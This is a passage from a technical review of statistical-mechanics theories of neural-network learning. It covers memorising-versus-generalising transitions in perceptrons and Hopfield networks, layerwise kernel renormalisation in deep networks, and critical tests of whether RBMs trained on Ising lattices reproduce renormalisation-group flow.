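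The jump from memorising to generalising happens in equilibrium, and an efficient algorithm may need a higher load to make it. A standard message-passing algorithm that starts with no information about the teacher stays in the memorising state until that state ceases to exist. For λ = 3, Benatti and colleagues' large-λ formula gives a load of about 41 for this point, more than ten times the load at which generalising becomes the better state.

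The line of jumps ends at λ = 1.94, a load of 1.98 and an overlap R of 0.58, much as the line between liquid and vapour ends at a critical point. There the two states merge and the transition is continuous. From a Taylor expansion at that λ, the load's deviation from its critical value is proportional to (R − 0.58)³, so the overlap changes as the cube root of the change in load, with a true critical exponent of 1/3.

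### Memories that see only noisy examples

In a second family of models, the units are the spins and the data fix the weights. A Hopfield network has N two-valued units, all connected to one another. The weight between two units is the product of their values, summed over the stored patterns and divided by N. Each unit repeatedly aligns with the weighted sum of the others, which lowers the energy until the network settles. In Kinzel's illustration, a network of 400 units stores the letter A and 31 random patterns, and it recovers the clean A from a noisy one.

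The network has three main phases. At high temperature it is paramagnetic, meaning that the units fluctuate freely. At low temperature and low load, where load now means patterns per unit, it retrieves stored patterns. At low temperature and high load it is a spin glass, in which the units freeze into an arrangement unrelated to any stored pattern. At zero temperature, retrieval ends abruptly at a load of about 0.14. *Mean-field message-passing equations in the Hopfield model and its generalizations* (2016) classes the appearance of retrieval states as first-order too: as the temperature falls, they are metastable at first and have the lowest free energy only at a lower temperature.

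Retrieving a stored pattern is memorising. One way to make generalising possible is to hide the patterns and store only noisy copies of them as examples. In *Generalization in a Hopfield network*, Fontanari (1990) calculated the smallest number of examples a Hopfield network needs to begin representing the concepts behind them. These representations grow out of mixture states, which resemble several stored examples at once and are unwanted in an ordinary memory. In *Generalization in the Hopfield model*, Miranda (1991) also found a critical number of examples in simulations, beyond which the error fell as a power of the number of examples.

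In *The emergence of a concept in shallow neural networks*, Agliari, Alemanno and colleagues (2021) worked out how the number of examples a network needs to generalise depends on their quality. Each hidden pattern, or archetype, has M examples, and each unit of an example matches the archetype with probability (1+r)/2, so r = 1 means a perfect copy and r = 0 pure noise. The network's final state is closer to the archetype than to the examples when M exceeds (1+r)/r. Agliari and colleagues also trained restricted Boltzmann machines on the same data and found the same threshold.

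Crossing this threshold is a gradual change in which of two overlaps is larger. Agliari and colleagues find a sharp transition in the limit of many archetypes and many poor examples. It depends on one quantity, ρ = (archetypes per unit)/(M r⁴). At zero temperature, the overlap m with the archetype satisfies

m = erf(m/√(2ρ)),

where erf is the S-shaped error function. The only solution is m = 0 if ρ is above 2/π, or 0.64. Just below that value m grows from zero as the square root of the distance to it. With 0.08 archetypes per unit, the two conditions require these numbers of examples:

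| r | Units that match the archetype | Examples needed to lie closer to the archetype than to the examples | Examples needed for ρ = 2/π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 6 | about 79 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 11 | about 1,260 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 21 | about 20,100 |

This continuous transition is at a different boundary from the first-order transition that mean-field theory predicted and Branchtein and Arenzon (1992) confirmed by simulation in *Categorization and generalization in the Hopfield model*. Branchtein and Arenzon's network goes from retrieving examples to retrieving concepts. In Agliari and colleagues' limit, the network retrieves nothing on one side of the transition, and the overlap starts from zero on the other.

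Other ways of setting the weights also produce both gradual and sudden changes. Summing over examples, as Hopfield did, lets related examples interfere with one another, while the standard correction stores each example so faithfully that the archetype is lost. *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks* (Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues, 2026) corrects only for the average similarity between examples. Its network can settle near an archetype in a state that resembles all its examples equally, favours one of them, or favours all but one. As the load changes, some of these states merge smoothly and others disappear abruptly.

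All the generalising states are metastable. The state of lowest free energy is the same as in the ordinary Hopfield network, so a network would eventually lose the concept, though the time this takes grows exponentially with N. Simulations with up to 8,192 units agree closely with replica-symmetric theory at low load. At higher loads, the theory must include replica symmetry breaking to match the simulations, which raises some limits by up to 30%.

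*Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024) reports another sequence of stages in a network whose patterns are combinations of a limited set of features. As the number of examples grows, the network first stores them, then loses them. Once it has learned the features, it stores both the old examples and ones it has never seen.

Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, studied Hopfield networks whose units interact in groups, with a student network learning from data generated by a teacher network. When the student's assumptions match how the teacher generated the data, the student can learn under exactly the conditions that would make the same kind of network a spin glass if it stored random patterns.

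### Does RG suit this boundary?

Spin-glass models have several boundaries. A perceptron can lose the ability to store random labels, a student network can abruptly learn the teacher's rule, and an associative memory can switch from retrieving examples to retrieving the archetypes behind them. Martin and Hinrichs do not say which boundary they mean, but the case for RG is weak for all of them.

The main difficulty in applying RG to these models is that they have no notion of distance. Every example involves all of a perceptron's weights, and every unit in a Hopfield network is connected to every other, so there are no neighbours to merge and no short-range detail to remove. This is also why the models are solvable. When each unit responds to the sum of a great many weak influences, that sum behaves predictably, and a few averages such as R describe the whole system. This approach, called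 mean-field theory, gives the location of the boundary and the behaviour around it for these models, so RG has nothing left to calculate.

Physicists apply RG to magnets whose couplings weaken slowly with distance, so long-range couplings alone would not rule it out. But this requires a distance for the couplings to depend on. Chen and colleagues imposed one by ordering hidden units by the strength of their coupling, but in a perceptron with random inputs all weights are equivalent, so any ordering would be arbitrary.

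RG is most useful at a critical point, because the system is scale invariant there. At a first-order transition, one state replaces another, and neither is scale invariant. RG can still describe such a transition in a lattice magnet, but it gives no unusual exponents. A weak field grows at each step by a factor equal to the number of spins merged into one, because the field acts on the whole block. Without a lattice, even this description is unavailable. The ordinary perceptron with continuous weights has no boundary between memorising and generalising, since its test error falls smoothly.

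At the continuous transitions, Agliari and colleagues' square root and Benatti and colleagues' cube root are the same exponents that mean-field theory gives for a magnet. RG explains why such different systems share these exponents and why they hold in lattice magnets with more than four dimensions, where fluctuations stop mattering. This connects the models to universality, but the Taylor expansion alone is enough to obtain the exponents.

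### Where RG does have a role

RG becomes necessary once a spin glass has a geometry. In a lattice spin glass, each spin has random couplings only to its nearest neighbours, so one can merge blocks of spins and follow how the distribution of couplings changes. In three dimensions the transition is continuous. According to standard theory, mean-field exponents hold only above six dimensions. Below six, fluctuations change the exponents, and RG is one of the main ways to calculate them.

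Hierarchical models have a simpler geometry, in which spins form pairs, pairs form fours, and so on, with couplings that weaken at each level. In a hierarchical magnet, one RG step exactly transforms the distribution of a block's total magnetisation into that of a block twice as large. With random couplings the step is no longer exact, but the blocks still define a series of scales. The same construction can add distance to a Hopfield memory, so that blocks far apart barely influence each other and could hold different patterns.

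In these systems, though, RG locates the point where spins freeze or a memory fails. Locating the boundary between memorising and generalising would require a learning problem with a teacher or an archetype, a geometry for its weights or units, and preferably a continuous transition. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have located this boundary by an RG calculation, in a spin-glass model or any other.

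Jefferson and colleagues come close with a flow that identifies which kernel modes a network can learn, but the learned share of a mode changes smoothly across that threshold. Chen and colleagues also come close by estimating exponents for grokking, but that jump occurs during training rather than as the amount of data changes, and they located it using measured test accuracy.

Baek, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *GenEFT*, predicted a boundary between memorising and generalising without using the RG, and checked it in small trained networks. The networks learned relations among 30 items, such as whether two numbers leave the same remainder after division by 3. An encoder gives each item a position, and a decoder turns pairs of positions into an answer. The paper treats two items of the same class as particles joined by a spring that weakens as the decoder learns. If the particles meet before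 the spring becomes too weak, the network has found the class and generalises. Otherwise the decoder fits the items separately and memorises. The outcome depends on the ratio of the encoder's and decoder's learning rates. For all three relations tested this way, the measured boundary followed a line of constant ratio, as predicted. The theory has only a few variables from the start, so it involves no coarse-graining.

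## Integrating out the weights of a deep network layer by layer

Most of the spin-glass models of learning have a single layer of adjustable weights. In a deep network the weights of successive layers multiply one another, so summing over all their settings is much harder. In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) found an exact way to compute this sum for linear networks, whose units pass on their weighted input unchanged. Their method, back-propagating kernel renormalisation, sums over the weights one layer at a time, starting at the output.

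A deep linear network can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has. Training it is still a non-linear problem because the output depends on products of weights.

The calculation requires the number of units in a hidden layer, N, and the number of examples, P, to be large, with their ratio P/N, the load, held fixed. The Gaussian process used for very wide networks requires N to be much larger than P. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* points out that, for networks 100 to 1,000 units wide, this restricts the Gaussian process to relatively few examples.

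### From the output back to the input

Li and Sompolinsky use the same Boltzmann distribution over weights as in Langevin training, mostly in the limit of zero temperature. In that limit the network fits every training example, and among the weight settings that do so, those with smaller weights are more likely. Before training, each weight has mean zero and variance C/N, as in the untrained networks that *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* describes.

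The first step integrates out the output weights. They enter the output linearly, so the integral is Gaussian. It gives each setting of the remaining weights a probability proportional to their prior probability multiplied by

e^(−½ Yᵀ K⁻¹ Y) / √(det K).

Y is the list of P training labels, and K is a P × P matrix whose entries measure how similarly the last hidden layer responds to each pair of examples. The expression is, up to a constant, the probability density of random output weights producing exactly the training labels.

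The next step integrates out the weights of the last hidden layer. Its N units contribute N identical factors, and all of them depend on the same single number. When N is large, one value of that number dominates the integral. What remains has the same form as before, with the previous layer's similarity table multiplied by a scalar u. The procedure then repeats until it reaches the input, where the similarity table K₀ depends only on the training inputs. With L hidden layers the final table is u^L K₀, and u solves

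1 − u/C = (P/N) × (1 − r/u^L), where r = Yᵀ K₀⁻¹ Y / P.

The data enter this equation only through r, which is one on average when the labels come from a linear model with no hidden layers and random weights. It is smaller when the labels are small or follow the directions in which the inputs vary most, and larger when the labels depend on directions in which the inputs hardly vary.

At zero temperature, the average prediction for a new input is the same as for an infinitely wide network, whatever the width or depth. The scalar affects only the variance of the prediction, which is u^L times that of a network with no hidden layers. Test error is the squared error of the average prediction plus this variance, so the architecture affects test error only through u^L.

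### One hidden layer, worked out

With L = 1 and C = 1 the equation is quadratic, and its positive solution is

u = ½ [ 1 − P/N + √((1 − P/N)² + 4rP/N) ].

| Examples per hidden unit, P/N | u for r = 0.5 | u for r = 1 | u for r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.84 |

In a very wide network, the weights' initial variance determines u. As the load grows, u moves towards r, which the data determine. A narrower network has a lower variance and generalises better when r is 0.5, but extra width helps when r is 2. Li and Sompolinsky's general rule is that test error rises with width if C^L is greater than r and falls if it is smaller.

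They call the square root of C the noise because it controls how much the weights fluctuate at zero temperature. Its effect depends on whether the network has more hidden units than examples. With one hidden layer and labels for which r = 1 at C = 1, raising C to 100 increases the variance of an infinitely wide network's predictions 10,000-fold. The variance grows about 5,000-fold with two hidden units per example, but only doubles with two examples per hidden unit.

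A layer with more units than examples can fit any labels through its output weights alone, so the hidden weights stay free to fluctuate. A layer with fewer units than examples can fit the labels only if the hidden weights adapt, which limits their fluctuations however large C is.

An infinitely wide linear network works at large depth only at critical initialisation, C = 1. At finite load, however, u approaches one as layers are added and u^L settles at a finite value, provided that C(1 − P/N) is below one. For example, with C = 1.5, half as many examples as hidden units, and labels for which rC = 0.8, u^L is 1.55 after 50 hidden layers, whereas the infinite-width formula gives about 640 million.

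### How well the scalar predicts test error

Li and Sompolinsky compared the formulas for linear networks with simulations on artificial data whose test inputs were noisy copies of the training inputs. The simulated errors followed the formulas as width, depth and noise varied, even where the infinite-width theory was far off.

They then tried the same equation on ReLU networks, where it is only a guess. They replaced K₀ with the similarity table of an infinitely wide ReLU network and kept a single scalar. For one hidden layer, the equation predicted test error closely on both artificial data and telling handwritten zeros from ones, even with about ten examples per hidden unit. Its predictions remained reasonable up to about five hidden layers and failed for deeper networks. They also failed when the number of weights fell to about the number of examples, where the simulated test error peaks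 but the predicted curve is smooth.

Li and Sompolinsky expected the failure in deep networks. In an infinitely wide non-linear network, the similarity table loses its information about the inputs as depth increases. At finite width, they expected training to change the table's shape as well as its size, and a single scalar cannot describe a change in shape.

### Non-linear units

Integrating backwards does not work for non-linear units, so Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues integrate forwards from the input in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks* (2022). The hard part is finding the distribution of a sum, over all examples, of non-linear functions of correlated Gaussian signals. They use an extension of the central limit theorem to argue that this sum is also Gaussian when P and N are both large.

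For one hidden layer and an activation function with zero mean, they obtain the quadratic solution given above, with r containing the non-linear network's infinite-width kernel, so the table applies to these networks too. They conjecture that the result is exact in the limit. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sets out the same approach and describes it as somewhat less rigorous than the infinite-width theory.

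At finite width, the hidden layer's random strength affects all outputs together, so the outputs follow a Student's t distribution, which is a Gaussian whose overall variance is itself random. The scalar is an estimate of that variance based on the training labels.

Pacelli and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST digits, using Langevin dynamics, and compared the measured test error with the formula at several widths and training-set sizes. As predicted, error rose with width when r was below one and fell when r was above one. They also confirmed that a smaller initial variance for the output weights lowers test error at every width, and that the error stops depending on width once this variance is small enough.

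In deeper networks, each layer has its own scalar, and the scalars are nested because each layer's kernel is a non-linear function of the previous layer's kernel. Near infinite width, the change in test error is proportional to (P/N)(r − 1), with r now computed from the deep kernel. For ReLU networks, r grows quickly with depth. In a test with 100 examples, finite networks beat the infinite-width prediction only on MNIST and only at depths below three.

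The theory describes networks that fit their training data perfectly, so it does not cover the regime where P is much larger than N. It also assumes that training has reached equilibrium.

### A factor for every pair of patches

Adjusting a single scalar is a very limited kind of learning. Aiudi, Pacelli and colleagues (2023), in *Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning*, note that in a fully connected network with one hidden layer the scalar always appears multiplied by the initial variance of the output weights. An infinitely wide network can therefore match the test error of any such finite network if that variance is adjusted, so a finite network cannot have a lower test error than the best-tuned infinite one.

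In a convolutional network, by contrast, each unit sees only a patch of the image, and a set of units called a filter applies the same weights to every patch. The kernel compares patch i of one image with patch j of another. In the infinite-width limit, only comparisons between matching positions contribute, and they all count equally. At finite width, Aiudi and colleagues find that the kernel becomes a sum over all pairs (i, j), each with its own factor. To first order in P/N, a pair's factor changes according to how closely the similarity between those two patches matches the pattern of the labels. They call this local kernel renormalisation.

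For an image of 28 × 28 pixels cut into four patches of 14 × 14, the three kinds of network adjust different numbers of factors:

| One-hidden-layer network | What the training data can adjust | Number of factors |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | One overall scalar | 1 |
| Patches, separate weights for each | One factor per patch | 4 |
| Patches, shared weights (convolutional) | One factor per pair of patches | 16 |

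Patches of 7 × 7 pixels would give the convolutional network 256 factors. Both ingredients are necessary, because without shared weights the kernel contains no comparisons between different positions.

Aiudi and colleagues could not measure the factors directly, so they tested two consequences. The first is about how much training changes the similarities between examples in the hidden layer. When P and N grow together, the change should vanish as 1/N in a fully connected network but not in a convolutional one. Simulations on random inputs with labels from a linear rule agreed in both cases, although the networks were trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and the theory assumes equilibrium sampling.

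The second consequence concerns test error. Aiudi and colleagues trained networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes, with strong regularisation. As width increased, the fully connected network's error fell steadily towards its infinite-width value, while convolutional networks did best with about 50 filters and then got worse. This agrees qualitatively with the theory, but they did not calculate the test-error curves from the factors.

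They also list ways in which fully connected networks might still learn features. If the number of examples approaches the number of weights, quantities beyond the kernel may matter. Practical training algorithms may not sample from the equilibrium distribution, and a different scaling of the output layer changes the theory.

### Solid layers around a liquid centre

In these calculations the hidden layers change little on average, and the theory covers only P comparable with N. Yoshino's *From complex to simple* (2019) examines how tightly the data constrain each layer. His networks have N units per layer, each outputting the sign of its weighted input, and he considers all weight settings that reproduce the training data exactly.

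He treats the outputs of the hidden units as variables alongside the weights, and requires each output to match its unit's weighted input for every example. With these extra variables, each layer interacts only with its neighbours, instead of with every other layer through a long chain of functions.

Yoshino's order parameters are overlaps, as in the replica calculations for perceptrons, but each layer has its own. They compare two networks drawn at random from those that fit the data. For layer l, one overlap is the average product of the two networks' corresponding weights, and another is the average product of their units' outputs over all training examples. Yoshino calls a layer liquid if both overlaps are zero, meaning the data do not constrain it, and solid if they are above zero, meaning the data have partly fixed it. A solid layer is a glass if the labels are random and a crystal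 if a teacher network supplied them, in which case the student's weights in that layer resemble the teacher's.

As P/N grows, the layers next to the input and output freeze first, and freezing then moves inwards one layer at a time through continuous transitions. The thickness of the frozen region grows roughly as the logarithm of P/N, so doubling the thickness requires squaring P/N. The network reaches its capacity only when the frozen regions fill it. By this estimate, the number of random examples a typical network can store grows exponentially with depth, while earlier worst-case analysis gives linear growth.

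For random labels, the solutions also form clusters within clusters near the two ends of the network. This hierarchy loses one level with each layer towards the centre, where none remain. Yoshino describes the landscape of solutions as renormalised into simpler ones with depth, and suggests that this helps explain why deep networks are easier to train than their size would imply.

The 2019 theory neglected closed loops of connections, which is not justified when every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Yoshino (2023), in *Spatially heterogeneous learning by a deep student machine*, removed this problem by having each unit take input from c randomly chosen units, where c is large but much smaller than N. The chance of closing a short loop is then about c/N, which vanishes as N grows. The replica solution becomes exact, and the main results of the 2019 theory still hold.

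### A deep student and a deep teacher

The 2023 paper also calculates test error for a student that has the same depth and wiring as its teacher. Once the network is deep enough to keep a liquid centre, the test error no longer depends on depth. The student generalises even though its central weights have no overlap with the teacher's.

Yoshino checked this with Monte Carlo simulations, which propose random weight changes and accept or reject each one. The student networks reached equilibrium from random starting weights without having to cross energy barriers. Their overlap with the teacher was high near the input and output and low in the middle. In deep networks, test error no longer depended on depth.

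A small overlap remained in the middle because the simulated networks were finite. The boundary between solid and liquid was blurred, but sharpened as the width, the number of inputs per unit or the depth grew. Yoshino thinks the remaining overlap connects the two solid regions. Reducing either the width or the effective dimension of the data lowered test error significantly. According to the theory, both changes strengthen the loop effects that the exact solution leaves out, so the solution misses something that helps these networks generalise.

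The set-up favours the student, which is given everything about the teacher except its weights and, in the basic version, receives purely random inputs. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) extends the work to standard real-world data. Its numerical experiments again show solid layers on either side of a liquid centre, and it maps where they occur as the amount of data and the depth vary.

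### What "renormalisation" means here

Li and Sompolinsky call their method's analogy with RG limited because the method has no obvious notion of coarse-graining. It does integrate out variables, and each step leaves a description of the same form. The remaining weights also belong to the original network, unlike the signals that remain when one integrates out a layer in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*. But the method removes weights by their position in the network, and the last layer is no finer in detail than the first.

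The method also has no rescaling, and u does not run as a coupling does in physics. The value of u at one stage, averaged over the weights of the next layer to be removed, equals its value at the following stage. Li and Sompolinsky's "fixed point" is only the value that u approaches as networks are made deeper. "Renormalised" here means that an effective value has replaced the original one, as with the effective ridge in kernel regression.

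Yoshino's theory solves for all the overlaps together, without integrating anything out between one layer and the next. The landscape simplifies because the central layers are further from the data. His teacher-student model still has features that an RG treatment of generalisation would need: a teacher, a continuous transition, and a geometry in which each layer interacts only with its neighbours.

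Lee, Lee and Yi (2024), in *Dynamic neurons*, also treat unit outputs as variables, and use this to perform a real RG step along depth. They sum over every second layer, as one sums over every second spin in an Ising chain. Their worked example has one unit per layer, one training example, outputs of 0 or 1, and weights and biases of ±1.

If each unit obeys its rule exactly and every choice of weight and bias is equally likely, a unit at 0 sets the next unit to 1 half of the time, and a unit at 1 does so three-quarters of the time. The difference, 0.25, measures the influence of one layer on the next. Removing every second layer squares it to 0.06, and doing so again gives 0.004, as each step squares tanh K in the Ising chain. This flow has a fixed point where the layers are independent. Lee and colleagues note that the procedure is difficult to extend to the width of a network, because the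 energy function does not keep its form.

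## Networks trained on spin models: does the known flow appear?

Simulated magnets offer a clean test of whether trained networks perform RG, because physicists know the correct flow. In the two-dimensional Ising model, each RG step makes a lattice above the critical temperature of 2.269 (in units of J) look hotter and one below it look colder.

Most of these experiments date from 2014 to 2020 and used RBMs with 100 to 10,000 visible units. Researchers generally trained them with contrastive divergence, which approximates averages over the RBM's own distribution using one or a few rounds of resampling that start from the data.

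### Blocks without a measured flow

Alongside their mapping, Mehta and Schwab ran a test on a 40 × 40 lattice at J/T = 0.408, slightly above the critical temperature. Their stack had layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, the same fourfold reduction at each step that 2 × 2 blocks would give. The training set had 20,000 samples according to the main text and 40,000 according to the appendix. After training, each hidden unit depended mainly on a compact patch of spins, and the patches grew with depth. The 25 top units were enough to rebuild the rough large-scale pattern of a sample.

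The network received the spins as a plain list, so it had to learn which were neighbours. But the penalty on weights forced each unit to rely on few spins, and at this temperature spins are correlated mostly with nearby ones. Together, these would naturally produce compact patches whether or not the network was performing RG.

Mehta and Schwab did not measure a coupling or an exponent. The exact correlation length of the Ising model at J/T = 0.408 is 7.5 lattice spacings, so three successive RG steps should reduce it to 3.7, 1.9 and 0.9. Comparing the hidden layers with these numbers would have tested the claim directly.

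### Reconstructions that drift towards the critical temperature

Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, measured a flow. They trained RBMs on 10 × 10 lattices at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6, with 1,000 samples at each temperature. They then gave a trained RBM a lattice, sampled the hidden units, sampled a new lattice from those, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. They trained a second network on labelled lattices to estimate the temperature at each step.

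Lattices that started at T = 0 had a measured temperature close to critical after a few rounds, and those that started at T = 6 did after about 50. Lattices that started at T = 2.25 stayed there. This drift towards the critical point is the reverse of the RG flow. It also occurred when the training data left out the two temperatures nearest the critical one. When the RBM had up to 100 hidden units, as many as there were spins, lattices drifted to the critical temperature, but with 225 or 400 they passed it and went on to high temperatures. Lattices drifted to high temperatures when the RBM was trained only on hot lattices, and to low temperatures when it was trained only on cold ones.

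Iso and colleagues suggested that critical lattices attract the flow because they contain clusters of every size, and so combine the features of all the training temperatures. The flow has an attractor simply because alternating between hidden and visible units is the standard way to draw samples from an RBM, and after enough rounds the samples follow the RBM's own distribution wherever they started. The number of spins stays the same, so nothing is coarse-grained. It is harder to explain why the samples look critical, since an RBM that had learned its data perfectly would produce a mixture of all 25 temperatures.

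Funai and Giataganas (2018), in *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning*, added an external magnetic field, which removes the phase transition. They used 10 × 10 lattices and chains of 100 spins, at 20 temperatures up to 9.5 and ten field strengths up to 4.5. For each field, samples from RBMs with 9 or 16 hidden units drifted to the temperature where the specific heat peaks. The specific heat is the rate at which a magnet's energy rises with temperature. In two dimensions without a field, it diverges at the critical temperature, so its peak coincides with the RG critical point. With a field, RG has no critical point for the samples to approach, yet they still settled at a finite temperature. Funai and Giataganas concluded that the RBM may pick out lattices with maximal specific heat, regardless of RG's fixed points. With 25 or more hidden units, the samples drifted to high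 temperatures instead.

They also extracted a critical exponent of 0.126, against an exact value of 0.125. They ran nine reconstructions from cold lattices without a field, sorted the results by measured temperature and fitted the average magnetisation near the critical point. However, the network that measured temperature was trained on real Ising lattices, whose magnetisation follows the exact exponent, so sorting samples by its readings may have built that exponent into the curve.

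### What the thermometer recognised

In *Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models*, Veiga and Vicente (2020) tested the thermometer network itself. They first reproduced the drift on 10 × 10 and 100 × 100 lattices, then removed information about the Ising model from the RBM's training data while keeping the same thermometer.

In one experiment, the training samples came from the mean-field approximation, in which no spin has particular neighbours and the critical temperature is 4. The samples still drifted to a temperature reading of 2.269. The reading was the same in a second experiment, where the RBM was trained only on perfectly ordered and perfectly random lattices. It was also the same in a third, which replaced the trained weights with random ones, redrawn every round to match only the mean and spread of the originals.

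At the end of the drift, the samples themselves differed greatly in average magnetisation per spin: 0.65 for small Ising lattices, 0.35 for large ones, 0.55 for the mean-field data and 0.33 for the ordered and random data. Only the thermometer had learned where the critical point was, and it gave similar readings for all these samples because it assigned the critical temperature to a wide range of magnetisations. Almost any process that adds some disorder to ordered lattices and some order to random ones would therefore appear to approach the critical point.

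This undermines the claim that these RBMs had found scale invariance, but it does not rule out that other RBMs could. Veiga and Vicente suggest repeating the experiment with a better thermometer.

### Correlations at different distances

A stricter test uses the positions of the spins instead of their average. At the critical point, the correlation between two spins falls with distance as a power law with exponent −2Δ, where the scaling dimension Δ is 1/8. The local energy, which depends on how well a spin agrees with its neighbours, has a scaling dimension of 1. Between sites one and five spacings apart, the spin correlation falls by a third and the energy correlation by 96%, so the energy is much more sensitive to short-range structure.

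De Mello Koch and colleagues applied both tests in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, using an RBM with 100 visible and 81 hidden units trained at 60 temperatures. For the spins, samples measured as slightly colder than critical gave a Δ just below 1/8, and those measured as slightly hotter gave a Δ just above it. For the energy, real 10 × 10 lattices gave 1.02, but the estimates from the RBM's samples never settled on a value. The samples thus reproduced the large-scale correlations but not the short-scale ones. Matching the large-scale correlations is a lenient test, since a correlation that hardly changes across the lattice is easy to imitate, and the samples were selected using the same kind of thermometer.

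They then tested Mehta and Schwab's proposal that each layer of a stack performs one RG step. The equations of the mapping constrain the visible and hidden distributions separately, and would hold even if the two layers were independent. The team therefore measured the correlation between each hidden unit and each visible spin. Averaging 2 × 2 blocks gives each block spin a single patch of strongly correlated visible spins. A stack with 1,024, 256 and 64 units, trained on 30,000 near-critical lattices, gave similar patches, and its correlations weakened with distance in a similar way. In a larger RBM, some hidden units responded to several separate patches, which block averaging never produces.

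The temperature of successive layers did not match. Repeated block averaging of a 64 × 64 lattice gave readings of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11, which roughly fits their expectation that the temperature doubles at each step. (Strictly, near the critical point it is the distance from the critical temperature that doubles.) The paper gives the starting temperature as 2.7 in one place and critical in another, which matters because a critical lattice should not heat up at all. A stack of three RBMs trained on critical lattices behaved differently:

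| Starting lattice | Correct RG flow | One RBM, repeated reconstruction | Successive layers of a stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below critical | Cools | Warms to a critical reading | Jumps to a high temperature, then stays |
| Critical | Stays | Stays | Jumps to a high temperature, then stays |
| Above critical | Heats at every step | Cools to a critical reading | Hotter in the second layer than in the third |

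The first row is the clearest failure to match RG, because the stack heated lattices that RG would cool. De Mello Koch and colleagues concluded that the mismatch casts doubt on treating layers as RG steps, but they found the similarities encouraging enough to continue.

### A magnet with long-range couplings

The encouraging similarities did not hold for a different spin model. In *Short sighted deep learning*, de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and colleagues (2020) used a square lattice in which every pair of spins is coupled with strength 1/r³, where r is the distance between them. In simulations, its critical temperature was about 7.7, with scaling dimensions of 0.53 for the spin and 1 for the energy. They trained an RBM of the same shape as before, with 100 visible and 81 hidden units, on 10 × 10 lattices at temperatures from 0 to 14.

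This time the flow reproduced neither scaling dimension. In the stacked network, the layers appeared to move towards low temperatures, whereas RG moved towards high ones. The team warned against drawing general conclusions from experiments on a single system.

The spin test may have failed here, after succeeding for the Ising model, because a nearly flat correlation no longer passes. With Δ = 0.53, the spin correlation falls by about 80% between one and five spacings. The failure is consistent with RBMs that capture how strongly the spins agree overall but not how that agreement weakens with distance.

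In *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for the Long Range Ising Models*, Aoki and Kobayashi (2017) trained RBMs to reproduce one-dimensional magnets with long-range couplings. The results agreed satisfactorily with accurate reference values from a numerical RG method. This agreement shows that an RBM can model the distribution, but it does not show whether the RBM's layers coarse-grain it.

### The claim that RBMs discard short waves

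Any lattice configuration is a sum of waves, and Wilson's form of RG removes the shortest waves, called high-momentum modes, first. In this group's most ambitious claim, *Why Unsupervised Deep Networks Generalize* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and de Mello Koch, 2020) argues that the weights of a trained RBM do the same, and that this explains why networks with far more weights than training examples can still generalise.

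They trained an RBM with 6,400 visible and 1,600 hidden units on 40,000 samples of an 80 × 80 Ising lattice at T = 4. They applied a singular value decomposition to the weight matrix, which splits it into pairs of patterns, one over the visible units and one over the hidden units. Each pair has a singular value, which measures how strongly the layer maps the visible pattern to the hidden one.

Three observations supported the claim. The singular values nearly matched those of a matrix that averages overlapping blocks of spins, although the team chose the block size to give the best match. The strongest visible patterns contained only long waves, and each corresponding hidden pattern was the same set of waves on the coarser lattice, up to a factor of two. The weakest patterns mixed waves of all lengths and had no such match. The same behaviour appeared in a stack of three RBMs and in RBMs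 trained on handwritten digits and photographs of flowers and clouds. The cloud result is weaker evidence because the team initialised that network with block-averaging weights.

The link to generalisation comes from counting parameters. The matrix has 10.24 million weights. Keeping only the 200 strongest patterns, each with 6,400 entries, leaves 1.28 million. These patterns contain no short waves, and dropping those waves divides the count by 36, leaving about 35,555 parameters, fewer than the 40,000 training samples. The hidden patterns add no parameters because the visible ones determine them.

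This comparison is fragile. The figure of 200 patterns comes from ignoring singular values below 20% of the largest, and keeping 226 would push the parameter count above 40,000. Each sample also contains 6,400 spins, so there is no clear reason to compare the number of parameters with the number of samples. The team did not vary the amount of data to see whether generalisation fails at the predicted point.

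The evidence about waves also has a simpler explanation. When every site is equivalent, as in a large magnet, the independent patterns of variation in the data are themselves waves, and in an Ising magnet the long waves vary most. Any linear compression that keeps the directions of greatest variation will therefore drop the short waves. The team's own check supports this explanation. The 200 strongest patterns in the weights largely coincided with the 200 directions of greatest variation in the data, with 177 of 200 alignment scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Photographs also vary most at long wavelengths.

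RG behaviour is harder to see at T = 4, because the correlation length there is about 1.1 lattice spacings, so the lattice has almost no large-scale structure. The team also did not calculate any coupling for the hidden layer, so the evidence concerns which patterns the network keeps and provides little information about a flow.

Their most useful result is a way to shorten training. They computed an approximate weight matrix from the directions in which the data vary most, removed the short-wavelength components of those directions, and started training from the result. On handwritten digits, two passes through the data from this start gave roughly the same quality as eight from the usual one. On images of flowers, ten passes gave better reconstructions than a thousand from the usual start. They judged these results from sample images.

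### Choosing variables by what they reveal about distant spins

For an Ising magnet, the patterns that vary most are also the ones that matter at large scales, so the experiments above cannot distinguish between these two properties. A system with strong but purely local patterns makes the distinction possible. Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, designed a training objective that picks out large-scale variables even in such a system.

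They divide the system into a small block V, a buffer zone around it, and the distant environment E. A network sets hidden variables H according to the spins in V, and training maximises the mutual information between H and E:

I(H:E) = Σ P(h,e) log [ P(h,e) / (P(h) P(e)) ].

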